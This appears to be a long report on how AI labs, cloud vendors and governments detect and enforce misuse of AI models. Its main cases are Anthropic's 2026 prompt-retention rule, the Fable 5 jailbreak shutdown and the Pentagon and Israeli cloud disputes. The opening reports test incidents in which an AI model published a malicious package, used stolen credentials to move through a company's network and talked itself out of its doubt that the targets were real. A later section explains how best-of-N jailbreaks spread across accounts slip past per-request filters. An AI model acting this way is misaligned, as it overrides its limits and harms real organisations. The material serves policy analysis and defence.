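In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious program to PyPI, a public software library. The program ran on 15 real systems within about an hour, and Claude used credentials it stole from a security company to get further into that company's network. Claude had considered that this might be the real internet, but convinced itself that it wasn't. In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it realised the target was real.

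The incidents involved no customers, and the models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public services. They are therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic treats customers who break its rules, and better evidence of how well it reviews its own records. The earliest incident dated from April 2026, and Anthropic had the transcripts, but it began its review only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI's models had escaped a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found all three incidents by the next day.

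Six of 141,006 runs were involved, or about one in 23,500, so a spot check would probably have missed them, though automated monitoring might have caught them. A lab or vendor that keeps customers' prompts has the same problem, because stored records help only if someone searches them. The case of Anthropic and Irregular also shows how safety checks can be missed when two companies work together, even if both care about safety. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have checked the internet connection or reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

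### Why the record depends on who publishes

The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed that Claude had broken into their systems. If Anthropic had said nothing, they might never have found out, and Anthropic's record would look better than it does. A vendor that kept quiet about a similar accident would appear to have had none.

Publishing enforcement successes can make a company look more vigilant than a competitor with the same record. If two companies each ban 1,000 accounts for fraud, and one publishes 20 case studies while the other publishes nothing, the first will look more vigilant, though it may also look as if it attracts more criminals. Neither impression would be justified, because both companies banned the same number of accounts.

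The figures that companies do publish can also rise or fall for reasons unrelated to how much misuse there is:

| Published figure | What it counts | What could raise it if the amount of misuse stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 832 (Anthropic) | Accounts banned for cyber misuse and analysed in detail | Attackers spreading their work over more accounts |
| More than 40 (OpenAI) | Networks disrupted and reported | A decision to report smaller cases |
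| 4 (Microsoft) | Developers named in the Storm-2139 lawsuit | More money for lawyers and investigators |
| 3 (Anthropic) | Incidents found in 141,006 test runs | A review of more runs |

Companies' own interests also affect which cases the public hears about, though this doesn't make their reports false. Anthropic's largest figures concern Chinese labs that compete with it, and it wants governments to take distillation seriously. A cloud vendor may be more reluctant to describe misuse, because its customers pay it partly to keep their business private.

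Enforcement records would be more useful if labs and vendors published the same few figures, such as their total number of business accounts, how many they suspended for each kind of misuse, and whether the first warning came from a classifier, a customer or an outsider. Figures for Claude would also need to separate Anthropic's direct customers from those on each cloud, and AWS and Anthropic would have to agree on whether to count a man with 29 accounts as one case or 29.

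## A case study of Anthropic's 2026 data retention rule

A company can search past prompts only if someone has kept them. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and required every service that offered it to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for businesses that had always had zero data retention. The rule covered customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own. Less than three months later, after complaints from large customers, Anthropic announced a different arrangement for them.

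### Why Anthropic wanted the records

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards and only approved organisations can use Mythos 5. If someone asks Fable 5 for help with a risky task in cybersecurity or biology, the weaker Opus 4.8 may answer instead. Anthropic calls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Covered Models and applies the retention rule to every model in that category. Older Claude models kept their existing terms, and the rule made no difference to consumers because Anthropic already stored their conversations. But it overrode the zero-retention agreements that businesses had negotiated, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026). A business that objected could only stay with an older model.

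Anthropic's reason for the rule was that some attacks show up only when someone compares many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards.

Suppose the safeguards stop 99 out of 100 such attempts. An attacker who wants help breaking into a hospital's network writes 300 versions of the request and sends ten from each of 30 accounts. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, there is about a 95% chance that at least one gets through. A filter that checks each request without storing it would block about 297 of them but could not connect them. No account would have more than ten blocked requests, which could easily come from a frustrated student. Anyone who could compare all 300 prompts would see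 that they were versions of the same request.

A provider could catch a clumsier attacker, who used only one account, by counting blocked requests without keeping the text. Counting doesn't help if the attacker splits the job into innocent-looking steps, because the filter may not block any of them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites an attack on about 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Stored prompts also help to expose stolen API keys, since a provider can compare a thief's requests with the customer's normal use.

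By default, nobody at Anthropic can read the data. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled route, for example after an automated system has flagged it. A log records each time they do this, and they cannot alter it. Anthropic deletes most of the data after 30 days but can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

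### How each cloud applied the rule

AWS built the rule into Bedrock's software. Each customer has a retention setting, and Bedrock rejects a request if the setting is stricter than the model allows. When Fable 5 came out, the only setting that worked was "provider_data_share", which let AWS keep the customer's content and share it with the lab. Customers could have ignored a rule that was only in a contract, but they had to choose this setting to use Fable 5 on Bedrock. AWS warned in its launch announcement that their data would "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Prompts to earlier Claude models on Bedrock had stayed inside that boundary.

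Customers of Google's Agent Platform also had to turn retention on, but their data stayed in Google's cloud. In Microsoft Foundry, a customer with zero data retention needed a separate Azure subscription for Fable. Anthropic stored the data from its own API and from Claude Platform on AWS. Customers on both turned retention on for individual workspaces, so a business could use Fable for one project and keep zero retention for the others.

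AWS later stopped asking customers to share their data with Anthropic. By the launch of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, Bedrock customers needed a setting called "aws_review" instead. According to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a copy of AWS's announcement, AWS keeps the content under this setting and Amazon staff review it. AWS now treats the old setting as equivalent to the new one.

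It isn't clear when this changed. A version of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* from before the September announcement already told customers that data retained on Bedrock stayed in AWS, which contradicts AWS's launch notice. It is also unclear how much content AWS ever sent to Anthropic. Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Anthropic withdrew it to comply with a US government directive.

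Keeping the data in AWS moved human review from the lab to the vendor and split the evidence between the two companies. If the attacker in the earlier example used 15 accounts on Bedrock and 15 on Anthropic's API, each company would hold half of the prompts. Either might still notice 150 versions of one request, but both could miss a subtler attack unless they compared their findings. The change may not have made customers' data more private, because AWS's documentation lets it review any request to a Fable model, while Anthropic describes narrower access for its own reviewers.

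### What customers objected to

Many companies had approved Bedrock because no lab would see their data. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, the new rule made Anthropic a sub-processor, a company that handles personal data for another data processor. A regulated business that wanted Fable 5 therefore had to amend its data protection agreements, update its list of sub-processors, and check that it had a legal basis for each use. A German Reddit user called the rule a deal breaker.

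Health data raised a more basic problem. In the United States, a company that handles patients' records for a hospital generally needs to sign a business associate agreement, a contract that commits it to protecting those records. Some Bedrock customers had such an agreement with AWS but not with Anthropic, and didn't know whether they could get one. Without one, they could not legally send Anthropic the records, even if they trusted it.

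In Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock*, cloud security researcher Chris Farris argued more broadly that Bedrock was valuable as a neutral place between businesses and labs, and that AWS had given this up. Farris also worried that US authorities could demand the stored data from Anthropic under the CLOUD Act, which covers data that American companies hold abroad. Moving the data back to AWS doesn't solve this, because AWS is an American company too. Zero retention helps more because it leaves much less data to hand over.

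AWS made matters worse by giving customers' security teams no advance notice and releasing the setting at the same minute as the model. A company could block the setting for all its staff, but AWS explained how only in a subsection of its documentation. Changes to the setting also appeared in a different activity log from the one companies normally watched for Bedrock. A developer who wanted to try the new model could therefore have agreed to data sharing before the security team knew it was possible.

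Some businesses might use Fable without knowing it. Forrester warned that any software supplier could add it to an existing product overnight. The insurer, for example, might refuse to use Fable in its claims assistant but buy document software from a company that had accepted the retention rule. The insurer would then need to ask that company which model its software used and where the data went.

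*Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns* (Hale, 2026) reported on 11 June that Microsoft offered Fable 5 to customers in Foundry but limited its own employees' use of the model because of the retention rule. Microsoft had different interests in the two cases. Anthropic, a competitor, could end up storing Microsoft's code and business plans if employees used the model, whereas Microsoft earned money when customers used it and the customers took the risk. A vendor's decision to sell a model is therefore weak evidence that the vendor would accept the same terms itself.

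*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, but gives no number. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of AI reasoning, would not run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its secret questions. In an August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business if rivals did not do the same.

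### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets eligible businesses keep the stored data themselves. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customers included a quarter of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reported that eight members of a security group for large US banks worked out who should hold the data and the encryption keys, and when a human could look at the data.

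EFS adds a second check to the safety classifiers that already screen each request:

1. The service answers the request and puts a copy of the prompt and output in the customer's own cloud storage. The customer can encrypt the copy with its own keys. Once the data is there, neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy.
2. Automated systems read recent traffic together and look for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials.
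3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case", an alert that leaves out the prompts and outputs themselves.
4. The customer's security team collects the alert, looks up the conversations in its own storage, and decides what to do.

On Bedrock and Google-managed Claude, the cloud company runs the automated systems, and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic runs the systems itself for direct customers. The table compares this arrangement with the original rule, as it worked after AWS stopped asking for data sharing.

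| Task | 30-day retention rule | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Storing prompts and outputs | The company that operates the model | The customer |
| Holding the encryption keys | Normally the same company | The customer, if it wants to |
| Running automated detection | The same company | The same company |
| Reviewing what the system flags | Approved staff at that company | The customer's staff |
| Acting on a violation | That company | The customer first, though providers keep their contractual right to suspend it |

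Customers can choose customer-owned storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review independently of one another. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but customers who store the data themselves pay their cloud provider. This should not be much of a burden for a bank, though a small company might find it easier to let Anthropic keep the data.

Press reports differ on whether customers must keep the data for 30 days or can choose how long. Anthropic hasn't explained how the system compares accounts that belong to different companies when each company stores its data separately. EFS should connect the attacker's 30 accounts if they all belonged to one business, but if the attacker had stolen keys from 30 businesses, each business might see only ten blocked requests. The hacker who attacked European political parties that spring used stolen keys in a similar way.

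It is also unclear what Anthropic itself learns. Anthropic tells customers that alerts go directly to them and that no Anthropic employee needs to review their data. But Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes EFS as a way for Anthropic to "detect and respond to misuse". To respond, Anthropic would also need to receive some signal, even if it contained no prompts.

### How far the rollout has got

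Anthropic added Fable 5.2 to the list on its Covered Models policy page on 9 November. By default, every platform still retains data for 30 days. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications until they move to EFS. Anthropic's usage policy and real-time classifiers still apply, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement, for example if it finds misuse. Some companies that build products on Claude can offer the same terms to their own business customers if Anthropic agrees.

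The page still describes EFS as due to arrive in phases from the autumn, but the rollout has begun. Anthropic's *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026), published on 23 November, announced a public trial after Bridgewater, Salesforce, Stripe and others had tested EFS privately. EFS is available directly from Anthropic, on Claude Platform on AWS, on Bedrock and on Google Cloud. Microsoft Foundry did not yet support it when Pogorelec wrote two days later.

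Vendors also help decide who gets an exemption. On Bedrock, a customer that wants zero retention for Fable has to ask AWS, which decides together with the lab and grants exemptions to customers eligible for EFS. The lab's rule therefore depends partly on how well AWS knows its customers.

### OpenAI's different choice

In August, shortly before Anthropic announced EFS, OpenAI promised zero data retention to approved businesses that connected its most capable models to their own software. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding misuse spread across many requests. Like EFS, it uses software to look for patterns without anyone at the lab reading the prompts. The data can stay on the customer's servers, or OpenAI can store it encrypted with keys that its staff do not have.

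OpenAI designed its system to send it a label for the type of activity, but not the content. OpenAI would therefore know if a customer's traffic looked like a cyberattack, for example, even if the customer did nothing about it, which could matter a great deal if the customer were the attacker. But OpenAI couldn't tell an attack from authorised security testing by the label alone, so it would probably still need the customer to explain.

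Both labs ask customers to accept that software can read their data even if employees can't. When they announced the systems, neither lab had explained in detail how this would work or published an independent audit. Customers also want to know whether a court could order a lab to produce logs stored on a customer's servers. In a 2025 copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero retention, because it had never kept their data.

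OpenAI made its promise to its own customers, so a business that gets the models through a vendor has to check the vendor's retention rules too.

Competition probably affected Anthropic's timing. Sholto Douglas, a member of its technical staff, described the planned system on X the day after OpenAI's announcement, according to The Stack's *New Anthropic safety system will let customers keep control of data*. But Anthropic had already been working on the system with more than 100 companies, so it probably wasn't just a response to OpenAI.

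### Whether customers weakened the rule

One reading is that Anthropic gave up custody of the data but kept the detection it wanted. Wells Fargo's security chief described EFS in almost those words. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* noted that customers still had to store data that Anthropic's systems could monitor. If so, the objections improved the rule. If someone stole the insurer's API key, for example, the alert would go straight to the insurer's security team, which could replace the key.

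Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, emphasised the customers' influence instead. Anthropic had argued that it could not detect the most sophisticated misuse unless it stored data. It then let eligible customers use Fable with zero retention from September, nearly three months before the public trial of EFS began. This was a concession, because during those months Anthropic gave up some of the detection it had called necessary, although it may have judged the risk acceptable because it could choose which customers were eligible.

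The first reading fits EFS better when the customer is honest and an employee, a thief or an AI agent causes the trouble, because such a customer normally wants to stop the misuse. EFS is weaker when the customer is the problem. If the platform that hid dozens of life scientists from Anthropic had qualified for EFS, the people running it would have received the alerts. Anthropic needs to keep such companies out, or to receive enough information to act without them.

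Human review by the lab also has benefits that EFS gives up. Anthropic acknowledges that a person who checks an alert can confirm real misuse and clear up false alarms. If only customers check alerts, Anthropic may learn less about new attacks and its classifiers' mistakes, unless they report what they find. A bank, for example, might prefer not to report an embarrassing case of misuse.

Neither Anthropic's retention page nor its announcements of EFS report how many attacks the stored data exposed. Without that number, outsiders can't tell how much safety the rule added or EFS gave up. They also can't measure the rule's commercial cost. Anthropic's revenue grew strongly in the third quarter of 2026, but it might have grown faster without the rule.

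Anthropic was in a strong position to impose the rule. Businesses wanted Fable, and a customer that refused the terms could stay on Opus 4.8, so Anthropic was more likely to lose sales of Fable than to lose the customer. A lab with a less popular model might not be able to get AWS to build a new setting for its rule. AWS did not extend the practice to other labs' models, and its documentation lists only Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 as currently requiring human review.

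## Case studies of labs, vendors and governments in conflict

Anthropic could settle the argument over data retention because its customers and the cloud providers all wanted to keep doing business with it. Governments can apply stronger pressure by ordering a lab to withdraw a model, banning their own agencies from using it, or writing a contract that stops a vendor from refusing service. In four conflicts that became public in 2025 and 2026, the outcome depended on who knew about a flaw or a disputed use, who had the power to act, and whether they did.

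### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Amazon began selling it on Bedrock and had its own researchers test it. Within two days they found a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards) and obtained information about software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 should have withheld. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

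The US government knew about the flaw by 11 June, but accounts of how it found out differ. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, brought it up on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day, adding that other labs' most capable models worried him too. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate disclosure, in which Amazon called officials that night to share a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies called them that evening or the next morning.

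According to Nolan (2026), *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, an unnamed source gave Politico a third version, that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. It did not confirm that it had spoken to officials about Anthropic's models, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*.

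All three accounts could be partly true, but they give the vendor different roles. Amazon acted as a careful reseller if it tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, but was closer to a government inspector if officials had asked for the test. Its motives are also unclear. GeekWire pointed out that the episode was awkward for Amazon as an investor in Anthropic, but it may have helped Amazon as a competitor.

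Anthropic had at most two days to deal with the flaw before the government learned of it. Security researchers commonly give a software company about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The two situations are not fully comparable, because Amazon told officials privately and the flaw was in a service that anyone could already use.

AWS could have taken Fable 5 off Bedrock without asking anyone, though it does not appear to have done so. Removing it would have achieved little, because an attacker could still have reached the model through Anthropic, Google or Microsoft. Only Anthropic could repair the safeguards or withdraw the model everywhere, but the government could force it to act.

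Officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat". The source said the company was given no further details. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

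Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export control directive. It required Anthropic to get government approval before letting anyone abroad, or any foreign national in the United States, use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Both were offline by about 10 p.m., but other Claude models stayed available.

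Anthropic had to go that far because it could not check its users' nationality, and the vendors could not easily have done so either. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that enforcing such a rule selectively was impractical on a service that many customers share.

A few weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to end one telecommunications company's access to Mythos, reportedly because it suspected the company of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the lab did so quickly. A lab can remove a single named customer without much trouble, but the June directive named a category of people whom nobody could identify.

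### How serious the flaw was

That day, Anthropic said the jailbreak had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions people defending their own systems need to ask.

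Officials maintained that the jailbreak unlocked dangerous abilities. One told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, on which Fable 5 is based. A source familiar with the government's thinking said the order would never have come if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access instead of treating it as an isolated case.

Anthropic later tested other models on the same problems and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. All eight other models that Anthropic tested could also write such code.

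This is good evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran the tests and had an obvious interest in the result. A variation on the jailbreak might still have unlocked more, which may be what worried officials. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

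Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher at LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because the powers that Lutnick cited were never meant for AI models that the public uses online. Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the lab had notified the government of Fable 5's release several times and heard no objection.

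The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The model returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore it on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as quickly as possible but gave no date, so customers who bought it through a vendor may have waited longer.

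Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to get the controls lifted. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. If the flaw was as minor as Anthropic believed, the classifier disrupts honest customers' work while preventing very little harm.

Anthropic also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. The draft uses four criteria:

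- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find or obtain the technique

Amazon's finding would presumably score low on the first of these, given Anthropic's test results. An agreed score would at least have given the two companies and the government a common basis for their argument in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the plan includes a shared playbook for responding to jailbreaks. The playbook would be most useful if it specified how long a vendor should give a lab to fix a flaw before going to the government.

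### The Pentagon and Anthropic's usage limits

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, largely through other companies. Anthropic supplies the model, AWS provides the cloud, and Palantir, which makes software for the military, builds Claude into its products. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's usage policy for these versions allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control.

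The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how little Anthropic could see of the Pentagon's use of Claude. Anthropic had no access to the prompts. A monitoring tool gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the tool could not block anything. If an officer had used Claude to watch millions of Americans, the Pentagon would have known and its suppliers might have, but Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it.

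An Anthropic executive apparently questioned a military software supplier about the use of Claude in an operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, later cited this as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use. A lab that depends on vendors for information may therefore hesitate to ask for it if the customer is powerful.

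Anthropic couldn't have stopped a forbidden use, because it cannot access, change or shut down Claude once the model is on the Pentagon's systems. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could still refuse to renew a contract, or train its next model to refuse certain tasks.

Limits built into a model still apply when a vendor resells it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. The refusals were a mistake, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to correct them, but the limits took effect without anyone at Anthropic seeing the prompts.

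In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI made possible. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December that the Pentagon could call it in real time to ask for an exception. Michael took this as a demand for a say in military operations, though a business might accept such an arrangement.

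Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. But he threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk rather than simply switch to one of them. That label is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. His alternative threat was to force Anthropic to supply Claude under a law that covers goods essential to national defence.

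Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have stopped Amazon, Google and Microsoft from selling Claude to anyone, because all three supply the Pentagon. The formal designation a few days later was narrower and kept Anthropic out of contracts for national security systems.

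The effects still reached Anthropic's other customers. The General Services Administration, which later wrote the clause on AI and government data, suspended Anthropic's models on a platform that other agencies use. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that the full measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

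### OpenAI's different contract

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it had kept similar limits by other means. The contract cited existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safeguards, and would involve employees with security clearance. After criticism, it added wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater".

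Anthropic had stricter written rules, but it handed over the model and could not see how it was used. OpenAI accepted looser rules but said it would keep operating the model. OpenAI may be better able than Anthropic to enforce its limits if its staff can see enough of the traffic and are willing to block a use that the Pentagon considers lawful. Outsiders can't tell whether either condition holds, because most of the contract is secret.

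### Where the litigation stands

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The California case went to Rita Lin, the judge in *Mobley v. Workday*. She suspended the measures in March and ruled on 27 August that the designation challenged in her court was unlawful. In her view, the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given it no chance to respond first. She noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating after the designation, and that Michael had told Amodei "we are very close here" on the day Anthropic received the formal letter.

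The appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

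Lin had considered the same fear and found nothing in the record to support it. She stressed that Anthropic could not change a model it had already delivered, and that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each new model before using it. But the disagreement shows that a customer who wants no limits on a model may see a lab's ability to train them into it as a threat.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would rehear the case. Since 2018, the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government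 in three major cases.

For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. When the two courts first disagreed in the spring, MeriTalk reported that defence contractors could still use Claude for other work and that Anthropic could continue to serve other agencies. The September ruling seems to leave that arrangement unchanged.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

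Microsoft's dispute with an Israeli military unit began over data storage, not an AI model. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, kept recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure servers in Europe. Microsoft knew the unit was a customer, and its chief executive had met the unit's commander in 2021, but the company said it had not known what the unit was storing.

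Microsoft had looked into the Israeli military's use of its technology earlier that year. In May it said it had found no evidence that the technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, but acknowledged that it could not see everything customers did with its products. The journalists had better information because they could draw on leaked documents and on sources inside Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

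Microsoft owned the cloud, so it could switch services off, and its terms gave it grounds to do so by prohibiting mass surveillance of civilians. It hired an outside law firm to investigate. To respect the customer's privacy, the investigators did not open the stored data. They relied on Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages, and found support for parts of the newspaper's report.

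On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The ministry kept its other services. A vendor can therefore confirm a violation from its business records once somebody has told it what to look for, although Microsoft had held many of those records for years without acting on them.

The *Guardian*'s sources said the unit had moved its data by then, within days of the first article, and planned to use AWS instead. Amazon did not comment on that report. If the sources were right, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance but did not stop it.

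The case has only a limited bearing on AI models. A database of phone calls doesn't need Claude or GPT, and a safety classifier that checks prompts wouldn't detect it. But the services that Microsoft disabled included AI. The Associated Press had reported in February 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI rose steeply after the Hamas attack of October 2023. OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. It would have depended on Microsoft to discover and stop any violation of OpenAI's policies, as it does with other Azure customers.

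### The Nimbus contract

A vendor can also agree in advance not to cut off a customer that breaks its rules. In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a contract worth about $1.2 billion to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government, including its military. In October 2025 the same three news organisations, citing leaked government documents, reported that the contract forbids the companies from suspending or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. Israeli officials reportedly wanted this protection in case employees or shareholders pressed the companies to withdraw.

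The Intercept reported in 2025 that, before Google signed the contract, an internal assessment had warned that the company would have little insight into or control over how Israel used the technology.

Google has said that Israeli ministries using Nimbus must follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work. The full contract is secret, so outsiders can't settle the disagreement. Both accounts could be accurate. The contract might oblige Israel to follow an acceptable use policy but bar Google from imposing the usual penalty for a violation, which is closing the account. Google could then only complain, and perhaps sue.

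Neither company has announced any restriction on Israel's use of Nimbus. Google dismissed about 50 employees after protests against the contract in 2024. Microsoft had also bid for Nimbus, and the *Guardian*'s sources said its bid suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If that is true, competition can reward the vendor that promises the least enforcement, since Microsoft lost the contract partly because it wanted to keep a power that it later used against Unit 8200.

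Nimbus is mainly a contract for computing and storage, but it also includes AI tools. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2025 that a Google employee had requested access to Gemini for the Israeli military as recently as November 2024. Google both builds and sells Gemini, so if it promised not to suspend Israel's access, no other company could suspend it instead.

The promise could cause a different problem if a vendor sold another lab's model under such a contract. Anthropic's 2024 terms for Bedrock let Anthropic make AWS suspend a customer. If AWS had also promised that customer never to suspend it, a demand from Anthropic would force AWS to break one of the two agreements. There is no public evidence that this has happened with Claude under Nimbus. A lab that relies on vendors to enforce its rules would still be wise to ask whether they have promised any customer not to enforce them.

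### What the conflicts have in common

| Conflict | Who knew | Who could stop it | Who acted | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Amazon, then Anthropic and the government | Anthropic everywhere, each vendor on its own service | The government, then Anthropic | Model offline for over two weeks, then a stricter classifier |
| Pentagon | The Pentagon, and perhaps its suppliers | The Pentagon, since Anthropic could not reach the model | Anthropic refused new terms, and the government retaliated | Pentagon ban on Claude, with conflicting court rulings |
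| Unit 8200 | The unit, then journalists | Microsoft, on its own cloud | Microsoft, after press reports | Some services disabled, data reportedly moved |
| Nimbus | The Israeli government | Google and Amazon technically, but reportedly not under the contract | Neither company, as far as is known | Service continued |

None of these conflicts began with a company's routine monitoring. Amazon's researchers searched for a flaw, journalists obtained leaked documents, and Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military might do in future, without any known violation. This is a reason to give testers and reporters a clear way to warn both the lab and the vendor. Monitoring may still be useful, because when it catches an offender early, there is usually no public conflict to report.

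The companies' power to act also depended heavily on earlier decisions about who would operate the service and on what terms. Anthropic had handed over a model it could no longer access. Google and Amazon had reportedly given up their right to suspend service, while Microsoft had kept that right and could use it four years after losing the Nimbus contract. The best time for a lab or vendor to insist on a means of enforcement is therefore before it signs a contract with a powerful customer.

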